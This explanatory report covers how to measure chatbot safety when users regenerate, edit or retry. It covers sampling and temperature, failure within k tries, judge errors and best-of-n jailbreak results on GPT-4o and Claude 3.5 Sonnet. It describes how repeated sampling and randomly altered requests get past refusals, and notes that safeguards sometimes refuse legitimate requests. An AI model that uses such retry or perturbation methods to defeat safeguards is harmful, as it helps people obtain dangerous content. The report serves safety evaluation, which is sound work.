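# Measuring chatbot safety when users can regenerate, edit and retry

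## How regenerating and editing turn one answer into many

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons, and usually test how well the training worked with a benchmark. They give the model a fixed list of harmful requests, a judge (a person, a classifier or another model) labels each response harmful or harmless, and they report the share of harmless responses. Often they collect only one response to each request.

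Most chat interfaces have a button that generates another reply, and users can also reword the request, return to an earlier point in the conversation or open a new chat. Each reply is partly random, so the model may answer a request it refused a minute earlier. A score based on single responses therefore doesn't measure how likely a user is to eventually get a harmful answer, and the two numbers can differ widely.

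### How a model draws a response

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A Claude token is roughly 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step, the model takes in its context, which consists of the developer's instructions, the conversation and what it has written of the current reply so far. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In a process called sampling, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply ends.

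Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. An explainer from the University of New Mexico describes it as a number that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. The mechanism is a division: the model first produces a raw score z for each token, and, as the programming site Real Python explains, the software divides the scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

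P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a reply could open in only two ways, one leading to a refusal and the other to compliance, and the refusal opening scores 4 points higher. The compliant opening then has a 1.8% chance at temperature 1, 11.9% at temperature 2, and about 0.03% at temperature 0.5. Software treats temperature 0 as a special case and always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

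A refusal is one possible result of sampling a response from the model. Any given request also has some chance, perhaps tiny, of producing a harmful response. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define this chance as the probability that the judge labels a sampled response to a particular input as harmful. In this report, θ denotes this request-level chance.

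Sampling can lead a model away from a refusal even when its internal state strongly predicts one before the first word. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that a simple linear readout, taken at the last token of the user's prompt, predicts almost perfectly whether the greedy response will refuse. It scored 0.992 to 0.996 across the seven models tested, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 43% of samples at temperature 2 departed from the greedy opening within four tokens on prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding. About half of these were still refusals in other words. The rest, roughly a fifth of all samples, no longer began with a known refusal phrase. Such an opening doesn't necessarily lead to a harmful answer, and temperature 2 is a high setting, so the result shows that sampling can move a model off a refusal but not how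 often this happens in a real product.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested more ordinary temperatures. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures from 0 to 1 and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draw) at each. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across the twenty responses. The labels were "refuse", "partial" and "comply", so some of these changes were only from "refuse" to "partial". Labels were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text, and they rarely changed for the 15 requests about self-harm. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Even so, the share of responses that complied was lowest at temperature 1. Larsen suggests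 this may be because the text became less coherent.

Greedy decoding removes most of the randomness but not all of it, even though it should give the same answer every time. Part of the 5.1% at temperature 0 comes from the judge. For one model, Larsen traced at least 9 of 81 such changes to the judge alone. Another part comes from how servers do the computation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how a server processes many people's requests in one batch, and how the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, which can be enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't control.

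Lowering the temperature is also becoming harder. According to Real Python, Anthropic's programming interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings removed from Claude Opus 4.7. Anyone who tests those models through Anthropic's interface is therefore sampling, even if the test plan doesn't mention it.

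### What the model receives on each retry

A try is any single response drawn from the model, including the first. The ways of getting another try look similar on the screen, but they put different text into the model, and every token probability depends on that text.

| What the person does | What the model receives | Is the refusal still there? |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerate | The same messages as before | No |
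| Resend in the same conversation | The earlier messages, the refusal, then the request again | Yes |
| Resend in a new conversation | The request, plus any saved instructions or memory | Normally not |
| Edit and branch | The messages before the edited one, then the new wording | No, if the edit is at or above the refused request |
| Branch in a new chat | The conversation up to a chosen reply | Only if the chosen reply is the refusal or a later one |

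Regenerating is the simplest case. Cloudscape Design System's *Response regeneration* (2025), Amazon Web Services' guidance for people who build chat interfaces, specifies that the regenerate button resubmits exactly the same input and that the system removes every message after the regenerated reply. The guidance distinguishes this from typing "try again", which adds a new message after the model's refusal, so the refusal stays in the input.

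Editing rewinds the conversation to the changed message. In Ably's developer tools, an edit or a regeneration forks the conversation, and Ably's *Edit and regenerate* explains that the old branch stays in storage while the new one starts from the fork. The user can still view a refusal on the old branch, but it doesn't affect the new reply. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has added a great new feature* describes how ChatGPT's "Branch in a new chat" instead copies the entire conversation up to the chosen message into a parallel thread. The copy includes a refusal only if the user branches from it or from a later message.

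People who rework a request often do it in a new conversation, at least when they ask for stories. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) matched revised story requests in public ChatGPT logs to their earlier versions. In 94.2% of the matches, the earlier version was in a different conversation. This figure includes all revisions, whether or not they followed a refusal.

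Since May 2026, ChatGPT can carry information about earlier warning signs from one chat to the next, using short notes that OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) calls safety summaries. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns, currently suicide, self-harm and harm to others. For most other requests, starting a new chat clears the earlier refusal.

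The ways users can retry change from month to month, which matters for modelling them. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses*, users complained that once they sent a new message, they could no longer edit earlier ones or regenerate the replies. A later help page, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, says that users can edit any of their messages and retry any response. Users can still retry even after a model ends the chat. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that when the two models end an abusive conversation, users can immediately start a new chat, or edit and retry earlier messages to branch off from the ended one. Anthropic said it allowed this so that people wouldn't lose long conversations they cared about.

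### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose each try has the same chance p of a harmful response, and no try affects another. The chance that one response is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that k responses in a row are all harmless is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one harmful response is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of getting at least one is 9.6% in ten tries and 63.4% in a hundred. It passes 50% at the 69th try.

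The chance of getting at least one harmful response is different from the average number of harmful responses. A hundred tries at 1% each produce one harmful response on average, but more than a third of the people who made a hundred tries would see none, while others would see two or more. Angell and colleagues confuse the two measures in a footnote about a million daily queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. They correctly say that such a model produces one harmful output a day on average, but they also set the formula above approximately equal to 1, when the chance of at least one harmful output on a given day is about 63%. Multiplying p by k gives a good estimate of that chance only when the product is small.

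Regeneration fits the assumption of independent tries best, since each draw starts from identical text. Resending in the same conversation breaks that assumption, because each refusal adds to the context and may shift the odds for the next try. The formula then needs a separate chance for every try, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ), where each p is the chance of harm given that all the earlier tries failed. The model can also change partway through. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 help page, Plus and Go users get 160 messages every three hours, after which their chats move to a smaller version of the model, which may well have a different p.

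The formula holds for a single request if its θ is known and used as p. Using a benchmark's average failure rate as p requires a bigger assumption, that every request in the benchmark is equally risky, but real requests differ in risk.

### Responses, requests, conversations and users

If a test collects ten responses to each of 100 harmful requests and the judge marks 10 of the 1,000 responses harmful, the per-response failure rate is 1%. The model failed on 1% of requests within ten tries if all ten harmful responses answer the same request, but on 10% if each answers a different one. The per-response rate is the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell which occurred.

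The per-response failure rate is the right figure for estimating how much harmful text a service produces. Multiplying it by the number of responses to requests of the kind tested gives the expected number of harmful responses, provided the test requests resemble real ones. This estimate counts twenty harmful answers to one person the same as one harmful answer to each of twenty people.

Failure within k tries is the share of requests for which at least one of k responses is harmful. It measures what a persistent person can obtain, and it means little unless k is reported with it.

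A per-conversation failure rate is the share of conversations that contain at least one failure. If a person regenerates a reply four times and the software shows only the latest branch, a transcript of that branch contains only one of the five replies the person read. Counting failures per conversation therefore requires the full tree of branches.

The per-user failure probability is the chance that a person gets at least one harmful response in a stated period, given how often that person tries. Of the four measures, it is closest to what the public wants to know, but it is the hardest to estimate because it depends on user behavior as well as the model.

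Rates counted per message and per user can differ widely. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, compared with 0.15% of users active in a given week, a rate five times as high. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates were 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of weekly users. These figures describe users' states of mind, not model failures, and OpenAI warns that events this rare are hard to measure and that the estimates may change.

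When a test collects k responses to each request, its designers must also decide whether one success is enough or all k must succeed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes both measures for ordinary tasks, calling them pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed). An agent that succeeds 75% of the time can look dependable or shaky depending on the measure, because it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts but about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times.

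In safety testing, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k tries and the chance that all k answers are harmless add up to 100%. A model that refuses a request 99% of the time has a 36.6% chance of refusing it a hundred times in a row, which leaves the 63.4% chance given above that it complies at least once. To be safe against someone who retries, a model has to meet the stricter measure and be harmless on all k tries.

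Researchers who study attacks sometimes count an attack as successful only if it works every time. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) object that the standard attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds, treats a prompt that works once in ten attempts like one that works all ten times. They propose counting a success only if the judge returns a harmful verdict all k times. This is a reasonable test of whether an attack is reproducible, but it would be far too lenient to the model as a measure of what a user can get, because a person who wants a set of instructions needs to get them only once.

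### Who tries again

Some users who regenerate after a refusal should have received an answer the first time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 "can occasionally affect legitimate requests". A nurse who asks about a lethal dose and is refused may regenerate once or twice and get the information. The retry has then corrected an error without causing harm. An evaluator who sees only a refusal, a retry and an answer in the log cannot distinguish the nurse from someone with a harmful purpose.

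Other users do have a harmful aim and keep retrying by hand. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 tended to end conversations, and showed signs of apparent distress, mainly when users persisted with harmful or abusive requests after repeated refusals. Users' patience limits how many times they try, and the product may too. Under the GPT-5.5 allowance of 160 messages in three hours, a request with a 1% chance of producing a harmful response on each try would have an 80% chance of producing at least one, if every retry counts as a message. If the chance per try were one in ten thousand, the overall chance would be only 1.6%. Message caps can change, however. OpenAI states that free ChatGPT users now have unlimited everyday text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse.

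An attacker who writes a program to retry a request can make far more attempts than someone doing it by hand. OpenAI's terms forbid automated extraction of data from ChatGPT, but an attacker may ignore them, and anyone can run an open model on their own hardware without such terms or monitoring. If each try has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful response, 10,000 tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Angell and colleagues drew that many responses to each of 313 harmful requests without changing the wording. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but with 10,000 samples at temperature 1, it gave at least one to 74.0% of them. Some of these may be false positives, since even a judge that very rarely mislabels harmless responses has 10,000 chances to do so on each request.

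## Sampling the same request many times and grading the answers

To measure failure within k tries, an evaluator fixes the list of requests, the conversation around them, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the temperature. The evaluator then draws n responses to each request, stores them all and has a judge grade every one. Grading is the hardest part, because a judge that looks accurate on single responses can badly overstate how many requests have at least one harmful response among a hundred.

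### Setting up the draws

The wording of each request has to stay fixed, because even innocent rephrasing changes the chance of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 plain paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, and found that a paraphrase could shift that chance by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance was about 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 0.15% with the riskiest paraphrase. People who retry do reword their requests, so the effect of rewording matters in practice, but a test that mixes wordings can't separate it from the effect of trying again.

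Results can also depend on whether the evaluator reaches the model through its web interface or its API. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a test in which commercial models had to score a pseudo-scientific statement about human genetics. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs through the web interface but gave the same score every time through the API. The two routes can differ in system prompt, settings and filters, any of which could explain the difference. An evaluator who wants to know what users of a website get should test the website, or at least copy its system prompt.

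Testers should sample at the temperature that users get. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google without sending any sampling settings, so each model ran at its provider's default. Jordan also found that a low limit on response length can distort the results, because models that reason before they answer spend part of that limit on the reasoning. GPT-5 mini could return no visible text if the limit was under 2,048 tokens, and a careless judge would grade the empty reply as harmless.

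Storing every response lets the evaluator regrade later with a better judge or a stricter definition of harm. The evaluator can also check that each sample came from a separate call, since 100 copies of one saved reply contain no more information than the first. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) confirmed that each combination of request and temperature had produced 100 separate samples. Separate calls can still return identical text. In Jordan's main experiment, 23.3% of the pairs of GPT-5.6 sol replies to the same question under the same condition matched exactly, probably because the model's default sampling is close to deterministic. The log should therefore record an identifier and a time for each call as well as the text.

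The judge should grade all n responses, even after it has found a harmful one. If h of the n responses to a request are harmful, the chance that a random selection of k of them includes at least one harmful response is

1 − C(n − h, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 harmful responses among 100, the chance for 10 tries is 19.1%. Averaging this over all requests gives the failure rate within 10 tries, and the same 100 responses also give the rates for 1, 5 or 50 tries. An evaluator who stops at the first harmful response can't calculate these, and has only one response to check by hand.

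The number of draws needed depends on the measure. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, drew up to 100 responses to each of about 90 requests and found that average failure rates settled after roughly 20 to 50 draws per request. That is enough to estimate the per-response failure rate, but far too few to find rare failures. If a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful response on each draw, there is only a 4.9% chance of seeing one in 50 draws.

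### Results from small open models

Angell and colleagues drew far more samples, 10,000 per request. They tested five small open models on 313 unaltered requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. A small model trained for the benchmark scored each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and Angell and colleagues counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
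|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the count rose from one request to 56. Olmo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were only four requests apart under greedy decoding, but about 175 apart after 10,000 draws. Someone choosing between them on the greedy results would have seen almost no difference. The ranking can also reverse. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 draws per request.

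The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of draws, so repetition may not account for the whole increase. A single response at temperature 1 would have been a cleaner baseline, though temperature alone probably explains little of the rise, since Larsen found the lowest rate of compliance at temperature 1. More importantly, the right-hand column counts a request if even one of its 10,000 responses is harmful. The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B therefore describes what someone could get by automating the retries, and is a poor guide to what a person would get by regenerating five times.

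Larsen drew only 20 responses to each of 876 requests from each of four models, but the results show more clearly which requests are unstable. Larsen also measured how often one response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the most common label among the five responses at the same temperature:

| Temperature | One response matches the majority | Majority of three matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
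| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

On this basis, Larsen recommends sampling at least three responses per request, and more at higher temperatures. That advice suits a benchmark of the model's usual answer but not a study of retrying, because a request with four refusals and one harmful answer is labelled "refuse" by majority, and the harmful answer is counted as the error. The figures are also somewhat inflated, since the response being tested is one of the five that set the majority.

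Another of Larsen's figures comes closer to measuring failure within k tries. Out of 3,504 combinations of request and model, 454 (13%) had at least one "comply" label in the 20 responses. For those 454, Larsen calculates a median expected wait of 2 tries before the first compliance. The selection limits what this median can show, because a combination enters the calculation only if the model complied at least once in 20 responses. The longest possible expected wait is therefore 20 tries, and requests that the model would comply with only once in a thousand tries are mostly absent.

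The instability is also concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Larsen calls a request unstable if no label applies to at least 16 of its 20 responses. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of the requests about hacking, 20% of those about misinformation and none of those about self-harm. Copyright requests also received a "comply" label 45.9% of the time. The models don't seem to treat reproducing protected text consistently as harmful, which is a different problem from occasionally giving out weapon instructions. An average over all 876 requests mixes the two problems, so a repeated-sampling test should report results by type of harm.

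The share of requests that change label also depends on how many labels the evaluator uses and how partial answers are counted. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests changed label when Larsen used "refuse", "partial" and "comply". The share fell to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance, and to 11.4%, less than half the original figure, when they counted as refusals.

### The variation that greedy decoding leaves

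Testing at temperature 0, which uses greedy decoding, makes results much more stable, but rounding on the server can still change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the reply may also change.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a small example using one prompt and the model Qwen3-8B. With a batch of eight identical prompts, the greedy output first differed from that of a solo run at the 58th token. Batches of 32 and 128 gave exactly the same output as the solo run, so the effect doesn't simply grow with batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy results also varied with the type and number of graphics processors, and that calculating with 32-bit numbers, which round less coarsely, nearly removed the variation.

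Most of these changes don't affect whether the model refuses. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), 12% to 58% of greedy responses were identical from run to run, but the verdict changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, and the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) found similarly low rates of 0% to 2.39% across 15 models. More changes went from compliance to refusal (159) than the reverse (81).

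Kadadekar also tested whether batching was the cause by rerunning 55 cases from three small models in which a label had changed with the batch. The label changed again in 22 cases with standard server software, and in none with a setting that makes the calculation independent of the batch.

Running a greedy test a hundred times therefore can't replace sampling at the temperature users get, because rounding can only swap tokens that are almost equally likely. If the first word of a compliant answer has a 2% chance and the first word of a refusal has 98%, greedy decoding will choose the refusal however busy the server is. At temperature 1, a user would get the compliant opening about once in 50 tries.

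### How repeated draws multiply grading errors

Grading more responses also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless response with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k harmless responses to a request is 1 − (1 − f)^k, the same formula that describes repeated tries.

| False-positive rate per response | 1 response | 10 responses | 100 responses | 10,000 responses |
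|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63.2% |

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and each request is sampled 100 times, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests. A model that really fails on 10% of requests would appear to fail on about 67%, even if the judge catches every harmful response. The same judge would, however, add at most one percentage point to the per-response failure rate.

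In practice, a judge's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. The judge may repeatedly misgrade answers to one request, because the model always refuses it in an odd way, and never misgrade answers to another. This clustering leaves fewer requests with false alarms than the table predicts, but an evaluator can't know how many fewer without checking.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how large the problem can be. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without altering them, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. With a single response to each request, all three of their automated judges reported no failures. With 100 responses to each, the results depended almost entirely on the judge:

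| Judge | Requests with a success in 100 responses |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

Keyword matching counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a safety failure. Every set of 100 responses included at least one without such a phrase, but some of these were incoherent text that contained words from the request. Using Qwen3-30B to grade whether each response refused and how specific and convincing it was removed half of the apparent failures.

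The 42% figure is the best of the four estimates, but it is rough because it rests on one author's judgment without written criteria. Nguyen and colleagues also say that an automated scorer selected the best candidate from the 100 responses, so the reviewer may never have seen a harmful answer that the scorer ranked lower. Grading errors explain most of the difference between the judges, but they don't account for the large rise from 0% to around 42% with repeated sampling.

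Angell and colleagues didn't have people check the flagged responses, so their 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is open to the same doubt. With 10,000 draws per request, a false-positive rate of about one in 7,400 would be enough to produce the entire figure. But the same judge flagged nothing for 82.1% of requests to Olmo-3-7B, which would be very unlikely if it wrongly flagged many more than one in 50,000 harmless responses. If that limit also held for Llama-3.1-8B, at least 68% of requests would still have produced a truly harmful response.

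However, a judge may not be equally reliable on different models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B. A version of the StrongREJECT judge had flagged all of these responses as harmful, and the human reviewers disagreed with it about a substantial share of them. Four other automated judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced selection of the responses, and their accuracy varied with the model that wrote the response.

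That result is less bad for judges than it sounds, because the researchers left out everything the first judge had considered safe, including the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Only the doubtful cases remained, but in a test with thousands of draws, those cases decide whether a request counts as a failure.

### Checking what the judge flagged

Because false alarms are so damaging here, people should read the flagged responses. The work is manageable. Angell and colleagues had more than three million responses per model, but the flagged ones for Llama-3.1-8B came from only about 232 requests. Reading up to five per request would mean at most 1,160 responses, and a reader can move on to the next request after finding one that is clearly harmful.

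Kadadekar's study shows how much grading errors can affect the results. Automated labels suggested that batching had altered 0.51% of safety results in the three small models. One reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and accepted only 17 as real. Most of the others were scoring mistakes, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, though this figure also has some error because it relies on a single reviewer.

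*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of flagged responses are actually harmful, one flagged response is weak evidence, while five give an 83% chance that at least one is harmful. This calculation assumes that every flagged response is equally likely to be harmful, which won't be true. If the model never answers a particular request harmfully, every flagged response to it is a false alarm, and collecting more only makes the evidence of harm look stronger. Several flagged responses are therefore most useful when a person reads them.

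Adding more automated judges is a weaker remedy. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, which suggests that they tend to make the same errors. A single judge can also be inconsistent. Larsen gave a language-model judge pairs of identical responses from Qwen 2.5 7B, and it labeled the two copies differently in 3.61% of pairs. The judge ran at its default temperature, and setting that to 0, where the provider allows it, would remove some of this noise.

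The evaluator also needs to know how often the whole procedure gives the wrong result. Nguyen and colleagues point out that testing a judge on individual responses isn't enough if its scores then decide whether a request counts as a failure. The evaluator can test the procedure directly by grouping responses that people have confirmed to be harmless into sets as large as those in the real experiment, then running them through the same steps. If the procedure reports failures in 20% of those sets, a result of 50% from the real experiment needs a large correction. The harmless responses should come from the same model and cover the same requests. A few hundred can reveal a false-positive rate of 1%, but not a rate of one in 10,000, which would still make a test with 10,000 draws unreliable.

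Judges also miss harmful responses. A miss hardly matters when a request has produced dozens of harmful answers, because the judge only has to catch one, but it matters a great deal when only one answer in 10,000 is harmful. Reading a random sample of unflagged responses gives some idea of how often judges miss harmful ones, although a sample of reasonable size will rarely include one.

Finally, a response should count as a failure only if it is actually harmful. Broadwater graded 9,000 responses from each of two models, Gemma 3N and GPT-OSS-20B, under several definitions of failure. When only harmful responses counted, Gemma failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3%. Including other non-refusals raised the rates to 19.5% and 1.7%. Adding gibberish left Gemma at 19.5% but raised GPT-OSS to 7.8%. Gemma's failure rate was therefore 2.5 to 11 times as high as GPT-OSS's, depending on the definition,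 which a headline figure might not mention.

When a request asks for instructions, a sensible test is whether the response would help someone do the harmful thing. The human reviewers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* were judging whether the model complied, so they could count a response as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work. Usefulness isn't the right standard for every request, because with harassment, as Nguyen and colleagues note, the text itself may be the harm. The definition of a harmful response therefore has to vary with the type of request, and the evaluator should write it down before grading begins.

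### From small open models to frontier products

Angell, Larsen, Nguyen and their colleagues all tested small open models, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. The frontier products that most people use run on much larger models, many of which reason before they answer, and the companies behind them may add filters. The percentages from the small models therefore don't apply to these products. The same method can still be used to test them, and a single refusal is still weak evidence about the next response.

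Commercial products are hard to test this way. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded them partly because sending harmful requests often led to account suspensions. Companies also change their models without notice. Only one of the nine model names Jordan used referred to a fixed version, so anyone repeating the study may be testing different models.

Jordan's study contains some of the best evidence on frontier products, although its main subject was a persuasion technique. In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 benchmark prompts to six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Whenever a model refused a prompt outside the plainly harmful group, Jordan drew four new responses, each in a fresh conversation. This produced 18,072 conversations covering 4,518 combinations of model and prompt. In 399 of these combinations, about 9%, the new responses included at least one refusal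 and one non-refusal. Jordan used these 399 in the next stage of the study.

This shows that frontier models at their default settings can refuse a prompt and then answer it when someone sends the same text again. Most of these prompts were safe but looked dangerous, and the rest were controversial, so the result doesn't show that the models give harmful answers. For a user with a legitimate question, the second response may well be the better one.

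The same data also show why an evaluator shouldn't use the same draws to select requests and estimate their risk. The models complied 42.3% of the time in the responses Jordan used to pick the 399 combinations, but 23.1% of the time in a fresh draw for the same combinations. Choosing prompts that had produced at least one answer favored those that had, by chance, produced more answers than usual.

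Other results on commercial models support the same conclusion. According to *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, GPT-5.1 Chat refused to score the pseudo-scientific statement in 6 of 20 identical runs, and in 3 of 20 when the researchers repeated the test later. The model also gave mixed results at temperature 0. Broadwater found some failures in GPT-4o under repeated sampling, but that model is now old, and the definition of failure included gibberish.

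Filters could make products behave quite differently from the open models. Some filters check the request before the model answers. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit that used harmless strings of digits, some requests to Claude Fable 5.1 came back as refusals with no text. Putting spaces between the digits raised the share of refusals from zero to 44%, which suggests that the system was reacting to the prompt and not to the model's output. If such a filter always produces the same result for the same text, regenerating can't get past it, and θ for a blocked request is zero until the user changes the wording.

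With an output filter, a harmful response reaches the user only if the model writes it and the filter misses it. If the model writes one in 1,000 tries and the filter misses 5% of them, θ is one in 20,000. The chance of at least one harmful response reaching the user still rises with repeated tries, but much more slowly than without the filter. Testing only the underlying model would overstate the risk to the product's users. If evaluators counted every blocked response as the model's own refusal, they couldn't tell what would happen if the filter failed. Logging refusals and blocked responses separately, as Jordan did, lets evaluators calculate the risk both with and without the filter.

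A small extension of Jordan's design would provide the most direct missing measurement, the failure rate of current products within 100 tries. Jordan's 7,664 prompts included 601 plainly harmful ones, and Jordan sent each of those only once to each of six models. Drawing 100 responses to each harmful prompt from the same models would take about 360,000 calls.

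## Reading the results of best-of-n attacks

Most published results for hundreds or thousands of tries on commercial models come from attack studies, in which the tester changes the request between tries. In a best-of-n attack, a program sends up to n altered versions of a harmful request, and the attack succeeds if any of the responses is harmful. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) made repeated tries a standard concern in safety testing. With 10,000 altered versions of each request, the attack succeeded on 89% of the requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

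The 89% figure mixes luck in the model's output with the effect of changing the input, and it depends on far more tries than anyone would make by hand, so it doesn't measure the chance that a persistent user gets a harmful answer. Companies have also replaced both models since then.

### The original experiment

Hughes and colleagues used 159 direct requests from the public benchmark HarmBench, leaving out requests for copyrighted text. For each request, a program altered the text slightly at random, sent it to the model at temperature 1 and had GPT-4o grade the response. The program repeated this until GPT-4o graded a response harmful or it had made 10,000 tries. The researchers then read every flagged response and threw out the false alarms. They counted a response as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if the information was incomplete.

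| Tries per request | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41.8% | 33.5% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 49.4% | 41.2% | 11.1% |
| 1,000 | 74.4% | 62.7% | 29.6% |
| 10,000 | 88.7% | 78.0% | 49.7% |

A single try with the original wording succeeded on one of 159 requests (0.6%) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on none for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The figures for 10,000 tries are probably a little low. When a reviewer rejected a flagged response, the program had already stopped working on that request, so the request was counted as a failure even though more tries might have produced a harmful answer.

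The figures for 50 and 100 tries are probably too high. Hughes and colleagues had only one run per request, so they estimated success within fewer tries by repeatedly shuffling the order of the tries in each run. Each run ended at the first success, so a request that first succeeded on the 30th try has only 30 tries to shuffle and always counts as a success within 50. But a request that first succeeded on the 1,000th try also counts as a success within 50 in 5% of the shuffles. Shuffling can therefore only add early successes. If first successes are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, as Hughes and colleagues found, the figures for 50 tries would be about eight to ten percentage points too high for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

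In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) ran best-of-n attacks on small open models and had two automated judges grade the same responses. The first judge flagged 4.4% as harmful and the second flagged 0.3%. In a blind audit of 500 responses from Qwen2.5-3B, human reviewers agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. This manual review makes the results more believable than many later ones.

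### Separating luck from changes to the input

A best-of-n attack can succeed because the model happened to sample an unusual response or because one version of the request was more likely to work. To separate these causes, Hughes and colleagues also sent each unaltered request 500 times at temperature 1, which is close to what a user does by pressing regenerate.

They report success rates within 500 altered tries of 24% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and describe these as 3.5, 22 and 3.5 times the rates for unaltered requests. The last two names are probably swapped, because their own cost table has GPT-4o at 66.0% and Claude at 56.6% for the same number of tries. With the names corrected, the rates work out as follows:

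| Model | 500 altered tries | 500 unaltered tries (implied) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | about 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | about 2.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24% | about 7% |

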